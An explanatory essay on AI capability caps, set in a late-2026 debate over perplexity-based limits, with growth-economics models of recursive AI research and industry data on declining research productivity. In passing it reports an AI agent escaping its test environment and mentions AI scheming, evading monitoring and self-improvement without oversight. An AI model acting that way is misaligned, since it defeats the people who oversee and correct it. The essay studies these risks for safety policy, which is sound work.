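# Diminishing returns to AI research and whether a limit on AI capability could hold

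## What it means to hold AI at human level, and what pushes against the limit

A capability plateau, or cap, is a deliberate limit that keeps AI systems from becoming more capable than a chosen level, here roughly that of a human expert. Companies could keep selling and using the AI they have, but they could not deploy anything stronger until the limit rose. People who favour a cap mostly want more time for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, while the systems are still weak enough to control. Whether a cap could last depends partly on how difficult further AI research is. If each advance takes more work than the one before, anyone trying to exceed the limit needs longer to do it, but if AI systems can do that work, the delay may become very short.

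Progress can also plateau without anyone deciding that it should, but recent data give little sign of this. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 as evidence that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, still yields better models. Someone would therefore have to choose and enforce a plateau at human level.

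"Human level" is imprecise, since the same system can beat experts at one task and fail at another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes AI as already passing human abilities "in domain after domain". Anyone who sets a cap has to decide which abilities count. The ability to do AI research matters most to whether the cap can hold.

### Why stop at a useful level

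The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists three factors in developing advanced AI safely: progress on safety itself, the ability to evaluate risks, and "capability restraint", the capacity to hold back. His earlier essay, *AI for AI safety*, explains why he would hold back at one level in particular. He expects large amounts of fast AI labour to speed up work on capabilities enormously. If safety work cannot gain about as much from that labour, and the alignment problem turns out to be fairly hard, he thinks disaster is likely unless developers show great restraint. So he looks for a "sweet spot", a range in which AI systems are capable enough to do a lot of safety research but not yet capable enough to overpower the people they work for. A plateau is an attempt to stay in that range for longer than unchecked progress would allow.

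The range may be narrow or have no clear boundaries. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan from 2026, says AI systems will become very useful for the most important safety work at about the same time that scheming (an AI secretly working towards its own ends while appearing to cooperate) becomes a serious concern. Under that plan, the pause starts once AI systems reach the minimum general capability at which people could viably hand the work over to them, and it ends with the handoff. During the pause, researchers have to establish, among other things, that the AI systems helping them are honest.

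In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that by default there might be "mere months" between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI, though AI systems could do a lot of work in those months. In *We're not ready*, he estimated that if people developed such AI soon and on the current path, the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something much like it, would be between 10 and 90%.

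Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the options by how much political will they need. Strong international cooperation would allow about ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled rise in capability. A push by the US government alone might secure one to three years, and a leading company using its own head start would have two to nine months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China would allow, and so probably requires an international agreement. These are judgements, and nobody has a good way to measure how much time alignment needs, but they give a rough idea of how long a limit would have to hold. If it began to fail after three years, that would be ample time for some of these plans but far too little for others.

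### The exchange of late 2026

The heads of the leading companies used to describe limits of this kind as close to hopeless. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the most capable people, would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They argued that the cost of building it was falling every year and the number of groups building it was growing fast.

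In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. In his November sequel, he still rejected a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes people can build it safely.

OpenAI's contribution was a yardstick. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score it, one looks up the probability p it gave to the token that did come next, and averages over a text of N tokens:

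log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p

A lower average is better. Perplexity is this average with the logarithm undone, so a perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as of a coin toss. Researchers also call the log version the pretraining loss. Pachocki argues for this measure on the grounds that most of the varied techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. Improving the predictor should then improve everything else.

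OpenAI's scores gave the proposal some urgency. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's worry that the measurement might explain part of the faster fall. Mowshowitz doubts that it does, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

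*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length from a post by Pachocki. In that passage, Pachocki predicts further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits" and not to cross the first one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to some concrete standard.

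Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles, quoted in Downes (2026): there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and they want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, and it said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

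Altman and Brockman assume that AI will exceed people and ask by how much, so they describe a series of temporary caps, each lifted once developers meet its conditions, rather than a plateau at human level. As Constantin points out, they don't say how high the first cap would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that cheated. Downes thought the proposal was a fancy way of having no limits at all. That seems too harsh on the principle, since each cap would still apply until there was evidence to justify lifting it, but it is a fair criticism of a text that gives no number. Perplexity doesn't supply the missing human reference point either, because a score for predicting code doesn't show when a system matches a human expert.

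Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not reflect gains from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined capability measure that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. His second objection is that a developer could very easily make the loss look worse without weakening the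 model. His third is that a cap on pretraining would lead companies to put more into reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of misaligned behaviour is greater. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's data strongly supports the first objection. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the shift to models that reason at length. A perplexity cap set in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

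Companies could game a perplexity limit. In an example from *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might not agree on what counts as a trick when a company changes its training objective or the way it splits text into tokens. Differences in tokenization would also distort comparisons between honest companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict and would make the models appear closer to any fixed limit than they are. Scoring per character would remove that distortion.

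Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Because that limit doesn't account for later training, they would add other limits. Similarly, Kaplan would also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### What pushes past a cap

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) identifies another of Kaplan's objections, that companies can use the time while a limit holds to find better ways to train models. Changing how capability is measured cannot prevent this, because a limit on what AI systems can do does not limit what people learn about building them. Three things push against such a limit, and explaining them requires a few terms.

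Engineers measure computation, or compute, by counting arithmetic operations. Training compute is the amount used to produce a model, and inference compute is the amount used each time the model runs. More inference compute can let one model reason longer over a question or let more copies of it work at once. More and better chips increase both training and inference compute, and this is the first and most visible pressure against the limit.

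Better algorithms are the second pressure on the limit. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the same performance takes half the computation. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a certain size. After two doublings of efficiency, a run at the legal maximum produces what used to take a run four times as large, so the treaty permits more capability even though nobody has broken it. A cap on training runs also weakens when developers shift computation from training to inference. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws in several jurisdictions largely assumed that capability comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning at inference.

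The third pressure is that AI systems contribute to research effort, meaning the total work that people and AI systems put into AI research at one time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly used to build their own successors, and proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs. A plateau at human level would not stop AI systems from doing this research, and most of it may continue.

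Karnofsky asks whether a feedback loop between AI and AI research would work mainly by increasing the number of AI workers or by making each one better. A cap blocks only the second route. If a stock of chips can run 100,000 AI researchers, each about as good as a human expert, an algorithmic advance that halves the computing power each one needs would let the same chips run 200,000 without any single system exceeding the limit. Caps that don't restrict post-training are weaker still. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that current pretrained models are already good enough for further post-training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then probably build smarter systems despite a perplexity cap.

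If everyone obeys the cap, the discoveries accumulate unused, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Someone may leak or steal the unused methods, and a company that breaks the rule, or waits for it to relax, could very quickly reach the capability it would have had without the cap. They do not think this defeats the case for a cap, because an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the earlier delay. People could also avoid releasing the overhang all at once by lifting the cap slowly or never lifting it. Rules that restrict research itself are meant to limit the build-up directly, for example by capping research computing or requiring a waiting period before a new model may help build the next.

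### A runaway and a slow leak

Arguments about caps often conflate two worries. The first is self-sustaining acceleration past the limit, which many papers call a software intelligence explosion. Better AI would do more research and produce still better AI, so the pace would keep rising even with no new chips or human researchers. The second is only that somebody gets past the limit, perhaps after years of ordinary work. Kaplan is referring to the first when he writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The 2023 argument from falling costs and a growing number of builders is about the second, which requires no feedback loop.

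Diminishing returns can prevent runaway progress and still leave a cap on AI capability hard to enforce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a year and each later one takes 50% longer than the one before, because the easy ideas have gone and research effort has not grown enough to compensate. The first four doublings then take 1, 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 years. Progress slows every year, but after a little over eight years a result that once needed 16,000 chips needs 1,000. By then, many more groups could break a cap meant to last for Greenblatt's ten years, and each would have less equipment for an inspector to find.

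If AI researchers multiply fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, each doubling could take less time than the last, say three quarters as long. The first would still take a year, but the tenth would take under a month. All ten would fit into less than four years and produce a thousandfold gain. Some physical limit would eventually stop the doublings. An inspector who discovers a breach has years to respond in the first case and perhaps weeks in the second.

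Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find counts against runaway AI progress more readily than it counts in favour of a lasting cap on capability. To prevent a runaway, difficulty only has to rise faster than research effort can make up for. For a cap to hold, progress has to become so slow that the limit lasts until the work it protects is finished, or research has to stop, or there has to be a floor below which no algorithm can reduce the computation that a given capability needs.

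## A formula for research that gets harder as it advances

*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, published in 1995 by the American economist Charles Jones, gives an equation for whether research effort can grow fast enough to offset rising difficulty. Many models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, a list of his work with abstracts, Jones says this prediction does not fit the record of industrialised countries. In his model, a larger research effort raises growth for a while, but sustained growth requires an effort that keeps expanding.

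People who study AI have borrowed the equation and put algorithmic efficiency, A, where Jones had the productivity of an economy. The research group Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, writes it like this:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

### What the symbols mean

In the equation, A is efficiency, like the warmth a household gets from a litre of heating fuel. For AI, computation takes the place of fuel. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A by how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability. For the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it estimates that A grew by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings. The growth rate in the equation is proportional, so a rise in A from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 100 to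 200.

E is the research effort at a given moment, which in the example is the number of people working on the house this weekend. Two people looking for draughts will find some of the same ones, so they get less than twice as much done as one. The exponent λ measures this stepping-on-toes effect. Doubling E multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, which is 2 if λ is 1 but only 1.41 if λ is 0.5.

The exponent β measures fishing-out, which is how much harder further progress gets as the easy improvements are used up. A household may save a lot of fuel by spending ten minutes putting a strip of foam around the front door, but once it has done all the jobs like that, cutting the bill by the same share again means insulating the walls. With the same research effort, each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(−β). If β is 0.5, one doubling reduces the growth rate to 71% of what it was.

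The last symbol, θ, covers everything else that affects the pace, such as the quality of the tools. It changes how fast A grows, but whether growth speeds up or fades depends on β and λ.

Some papers multiply both sides by A and write the equation for the absolute gain, dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ. With β at 0.4, doubling A lowers the growth rate from a given effort by 24%, and the time to the next doubling depends on that rate. This form can still make research look as if it were getting easier, because the absolute gain from the same effort rises by 52%.

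*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that older theories of growth are special cases of the equation. If β and λ are both zero, technology improves at a constant rate however many people work on it. If β is zero and λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. This second case is the economist Paul Romer's model. It makes the prediction that Jones rejected, and adding fishing-out removes that prediction.

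The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of research effort produces before growth slows to its original rate. If effort doubles and stays at the new level, the growth rate of A immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ, then falls as A rises and ideas become harder to find. It returns to its original level once A^β has also grown by a factor of 2^λ, which takes λ/β doublings of A. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, efficiency doubles twice in that time. If β is 1 instead, efficiency grows by half a doubling, or 41%.

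### If effort stays fixed

Suppose a company keeps the same number of researchers for ever and gets no help from AI. E is then a constant. Multiplying both sides of the equation by β × A^β turns the left side into the rate of change of A^β, and A disappears from the right side:

d(A^β)/dt = β × θ × E^λ

Everything on the right is constant, so A^β rises in a straight line:

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + β × θ × E^λ × t

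*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the general form, which also covers research effort that changes over time. In this form, A^β grows with the total research ever done, discounted for duplication.

Each doubling of A multiplies A^β by 2^β, and since A^β grows at a constant rate, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take about 17, 24, 34 and 48 months. The fifth doubling ends a little more than eleven years after the start, when A is 32 times its starting value. Progress keeps slowing but never stops, and A eventually passes any fixed level.

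A larger team makes the line steeper without changing this pattern. With λ at 0.5, a team twice the size completes every doubling in 29% less time, but each doubling still takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

### If effort grows at a steady rate

Now let research effort grow by a constant percentage, n, every year. A settles into growth at a constant rate too, and the equation shows what that rate must be. If the growth rate of A is constant, then A^(−β) × E^λ must be constant as well. Writing g for the growth rate of A, the first factor shrinks at the rate β × g and the second grows at the rate λ × n. They cancel only if β × g = λ × n, so

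g = (λ/β) × n = r × n

A's growth rate moves towards r × n. If A is growing faster than that, difficulty rises too fast for the extra effort to offset, and growth slows. If A is growing more slowly, the extra effort more than offsets the rising difficulty, and growth speeds up. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research effort growing at 4% a year. With these values, technology improves by 1.25% a year.

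People can use the same relation to estimate r from history, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. If effort doubles every 24 months and efficiency every 18, r is 24/18, or about 1.33. When effort grows at a steady rate like this, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

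Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It works once growth is steady. If effort has only recently begun to grow faster, efficiency growth has not yet caught up, and the ratio comes out too low. We also can't estimate λ and β separately from steady growth. For example, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4 fit the same history as well as λ = 1 and β = 0.8.

In a later paper, Jones concludes that growth in income per person in ordinary economies depends on growth in the number of researchers, which in the long run can't outpace population growth. Human birth rates therefore limit long-run progress. AI researchers would avoid this limit because their number depends on how many chips there are and how efficiently each chip runs them.

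### If AI supplies the effort

Epoch AI considers a world in which AI systems do all the research and the stock of computing power, c, does not grow. Let A measure how much human-equivalent research a given amount of computation yields. Research effort is then the computing power multiplied by the efficiency, E = c × A, so doubling A doubles the number of researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

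growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Rising efficiency now makes the remaining ideas harder to find, through β, and adds researchers, through λ. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and the acceleration is self-sustaining. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, A grows at a constant rate.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.625, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 9% longer than the one before. If β is 0.4 instead, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before.

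| Doubling of A | Months it takes, r = 0.8 | Months since the start, r = 0.8 | Months it takes, r = 1.25 | Months since the start, r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 2nd | 13.1 | 25 | 11.2 | 23 |
| 3rd | 14.3 | 39 | 10.4 | 34 |
| 5th | 17.0 | 72 | 9.1 | 52 |
| 10th | 26.2 | 183 | 6.4 | 90 |

The two paths diverge slowly. After three doublings, when AI research is eight times as efficient as at the start, they are less than six months apart, and an observer with slightly noisy data could easily mistake one for the other. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take about 15 years on the slower path and 7.5 on the faster one.

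The two paths differ greatly after that. On the faster path, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time, here about 14.9 years. A reaches infinity on that date, shortly before the slower path completes its tenth doubling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. He treats the infinity as a sign that something missing from the equation must become dominant before then. The equation can still describe the earlier years well.

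Feedback from AI speeds up progress a great deal even when r is below 1. With β = 0.625, fixed research effort and the same 12-month first doubling, a thousandfold gain would take about 138 years. AI labour cuts this to 15 years, although each doubling still takes longer than the last.

The value of r alone also doesn't determine how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, because the doubling times depend on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r is again 1.25, but each doubling takes 13% less time than the last instead of 7%, and A reaches infinity after less than eight years instead of fifteen. Historical growth rates give only the ratio of λ to β, so they aren't enough to determine which of these would happen.

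This uncertainty affects published forecasts. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average estimates from three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives r ≈ 1.39. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which is the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect, and Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1. Keeping the same r but setting λ to 0.5 lengthens the 17 months to about 44.

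Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the equation for the absolute gain. The threshold for acceleration is 1 under both definitions, but the faster path in the table has an r of 1.25 here and 1.1 in his notation.

### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, more research always raises A, though with the same team each doubling takes longer than the last by the same factor. Ord points out that this lack of a ceiling comes from the simple power law, and that other equations level off. For example, if the growth rate is multiplied by (1 − A/K), A can never rise above K. While A is at 1% of K, the extra term slows growth by only 1%, so the ceiling would be hard to detect even with years of data from that period. A ceiling on A would limit how far the computation needed for a given capability could fall, which could make a cap last. Ord suggests several places where progress might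 level off, including the best that neural networks can do and gaps in the available training data. Chan and colleagues agree that physical and computational limits must eventually push r below 1, but say nobody knows how much progress is possible first.

The formula also assumes that β and λ never change. Cunningham and colleagues let them vary, and warn that acceleration at one moment does not guarantee acceleration later. A constant λ is especially doubtful for very large teams. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers whether a robot factory could double its productivity within ten minutes if its engineers would normally need a year. With λ at 0.5, the formula implies that it could, by hiring about 2.8 billion times as many engineers. Trammell argues that no number would be enough, because people have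 to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked models of this kind mostly against growth of a few per cent a year. A world with millions of AI researchers would be far outside that range.

Whether β looks constant can also depend on the units. Chess programs get Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength. Ord observes that their progress looks linear in Elo and exponential in strength. Someone who used Elo as A would see the growth rate fall towards zero while research effort kept rising, and would conclude that returns had collapsed. Erdil and colleagues advise using a measure for which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential growth. Counting computation, as AI researchers usually do, is a reasonable choice by that standard.

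The equation E = c × A adds several more assumptions. One is that thinking is the only input to research. Epoch AI warns that AI research also needs experiments, and if better software does not greatly reduce the resources needed to run them, the formula overstates the case for acceleration. Another assumption concerns A. The number of AI researchers depends on inference efficiency, the computation needed to run a system, but most of the available estimates describe training efficiency. More efficient training produces better systems instead of more of them, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that this raises effective research effort in the same proportion, which they call potentially questionable.

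The formula also lets every gain feed back into research immediately. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with the next. Ord proves that if this delay, the generation time, cannot fall below some minimum, A cannot reach infinity by any finite date, however much each round adds. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

Finally, the formula counts many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli points out that if research effort is a single total, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, so his own model separates how many research tasks AI can do from how cheaply it does them. Chan and colleagues also doubt that any number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius. They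 see this as a reason gains in capability might speed up research more than the formula implies.

A cap on capability would block those gains but still let efficiency improve. Ord says that with A as a measure of efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and that it gives something like a lower bound, since uncapped AI systems could also make themselves smarter. Capped systems could not, so the equation fits a capped world better than the uncapped one it usually describes. How much Tadepalli's objection matters then depends on how high the cap is. A million copies of a first-year student might never produce the next important idea, but a million copies of a researcher as good as Radford seem more likely to, because people of about that ability have made most of the progress so far.

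## Evidence from industry that ideas are getting harder to find

AI research is too young to have a long record of how its difficulty changes, but older industries have decades of data. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the pace of progress in several industries with the amount of research behind it. In almost every case, research effort had risen steeply but progress had not sped up. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

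### How they measured research

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If a hundred researchers raise wheat yields by 2% a year, and thirty years later the same 2% takes two hundred, research productivity has halved. In Romer's model it stays constant. In the equation with fishing-out, research productivity equals θ × A^(−β) when λ is 1, so β can be calculated from how fast it falls as A rises.

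The economists mostly had figures for research spending rather than headcounts, so they divided each budget by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If that average is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $20 million in a year counts as 200 researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain that without this step research would seem to be getting less productive merely because pay rises as the economy grows. The method also partly adjusts for talent, because if laboratories have to hire less able people as they expand, they pay them less, and the new recruits add less to the total.

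They set λ to 1, partly because economists disagree about its true value. If λ is actually below 1, the number they report as β is closer to β/λ, which equals 1/r, at least while growth is steady. Their results therefore still give a rough value for r in each industry.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Chip density grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. To measure the research behind that growth, Bloom and colleagues added up spending by 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The estimated fall was smaller, a factor of 8, when they used patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned semiconductors, and larger, a factor of 26, when they counted spending more broadly.

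The published article also measures the chip industry's total factor productivity, the part of output growth that doesn't come from adding workers or capital. On that measure, research productivity fell by a factor of between 5 and 13, according to Bui's (2025) summary of the article in lecture slides also called *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research effort on better seeds grew 6-fold for wheat and 23-fold for corn and soybeans. The productivity of corn research fell the most, by a factor of 52, because yields grew more slowly as effort rose. The falls are smaller when research on pesticides and weedkillers is included, and by that measure the productivity of cotton research rose by 1.3% a year. This is the only case in the summary of results in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to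 Find?" where research became more productive.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. That number shows little trend, while research effort grew ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Drug research was one eleventh as productive in 2007 as in 1970, though it recovered to about a fifth by 2014. They also estimated the years of life gained from falling death rates for particular diseases, using scientific publications to measure research effort. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less productive. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. If so, a young field may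 not yet have reached the phase in which ideas get harder to find.

These cases might be unusual, so the researchers also looked at publicly traded American companies, using growth in sales, market value or employment as a sign of new ideas. Among 469 firms with three decades of sales data, research effort nearly quadrupled and research productivity fell ninefold. That analysis left out decades in which a firm shrank, but productivity still fell six- to eightfold when the researchers relaxed this rule. Bui reports that the published article includes a further check using census data on American manufacturers. Their research productivity fell by 7.8% a year, or 6.0% if research is measured by the number of scientists instead of spending.

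Research could become less productive for every existing product but not for the economy as a whole, if new fields kept replacing exhausted ones. Steam engines ran out of easy improvements, but by then people had invented electric power, and semiconductors came later. Bloom and colleagues therefore made the same calculation for the whole US economy. Since the 1930s, research effort has grown 23-fold while growth in total factor productivity has declined, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double that often to keep the economy growing at the same rate, but it has doubled only about every 16 years.

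Bloom and colleagues calculated β for every case except medicine, where they could not express output as a growth rate. The last column of the table below gives r as 1/β. The crop figures cover only research on seeds.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
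| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 9 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Firms, by sales | Three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms, by market value | Three decades | −9.2% | 8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Chips have the lowest β in the table, although they are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because density doubled more than twenty times in those 43 years, even though each doubling raised the number of researchers needed for the next by only about 14%. In the whole economy, one doubling of total factor productivity makes the next proportional gain more than ten times as hard. Bloom and colleagues think society kept paying for more chip research because demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify the expense.

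### Is exponential growth the right benchmark?

Research productivity falls in these calculations whenever a fixed number of researchers fails to produce a fixed percentage gain every year. DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, a short note on the working paper, accepted that progress was getting harder by this definition but questioned using it as the benchmark. Going from a billion transistors to two billion adds a million times as many as going from a thousand to two thousand, but it did not take a million times as many engineers. Measured by transistors added per researcher, chip research has become enormously more productive.

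Bloom and colleagues concede part of this, calling their unit of ideas "just a convenient definition" and saying that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) write that they would have much less quarrel with a paper under that title.

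In the other cases, though, research productivity still falls when output is measured in absolute gains. When yields double and keep growing at the same percentage rate, the annual gain in bushels per acre also doubles, but research effort on corn seeds grew 23-fold. According to Bui, the published article makes a similar argument. Research effort typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so a different measure of output could show constant research productivity only if its growth rate also doubled that often. Nobody has observed a technology whose growth keeps accelerating like that for decades.

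Progress in algorithmic efficiency is best measured in percentages when assessing a limit on AI capability, because each doubling weakens the limit by the same proportion.

### Growth may measure more than ideas

A more damaging criticism is that output can stagnate while researchers keep producing new ideas. In an example from Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, breeders develop better seeds every year but farmers don't buy them, perhaps because a new variety is risky. Crop yields would then stop rising, which would count as a failure of research under Bloom and colleagues' method.

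The whole-economy figure is especially open to criticism because total factor productivity rises whenever output grows without more labour or capital, including when business shifts from badly run firms to better ones. The writer Alexey Guzey, who also disputes the case studies, argues that nobody should use it to measure innovation.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether research still produced patents and whether patents still went with growth. They matched patents to census records of all US private companies with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. When a firm increased its research spending by 10%, its patents typically rose by 2.6% in the late 1970s and by 4.8% in the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its later growth in sales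 per worker did not weaken. Growth that patents don't account for did fall, particularly after 2002, so Fort and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding firms back.

They also explain why earlier researchers saw a decline. Economists in the late 1970s and 1980s mostly had data on manufacturers and listed companies, and patents per research dollar do fall among listed companies. But manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents, meaning those unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones, dropped from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s. Much invention had moved to firms that the older data didn't cover.

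The amount of progress a patent represents can change over time, however. If one patent raised chip density by 5% in 1980 and a typical one now raises it by 0.5%, patents per researcher could stay level while each doubling of density took ten times as many patents. The steady link between patents and growth is some evidence against such a decline, as is the number of breakthrough patents per research dollar, which Asterisk reports has tripled since 1977. But Asterisk also notes that the stock market now values the average patent less than it used to. The magazine attributes this to markets no longer rewarding better firms with more customers, though it could also mean that the patents are worth less. Fort and colleagues warn that patents cover only some ideas, and that the unpatented ones may matter more for growth.

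Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The rising returns to R&D*, offer another explanation for why growth is slow even though research is productive. They find that a dollar of research by an American manufacturer adds more to output than it used to, but rivals' research has also improved and makes each firm's advances obsolete sooner. So firms must keep replacing what they know, and their stock of useful knowledge grows slowly.

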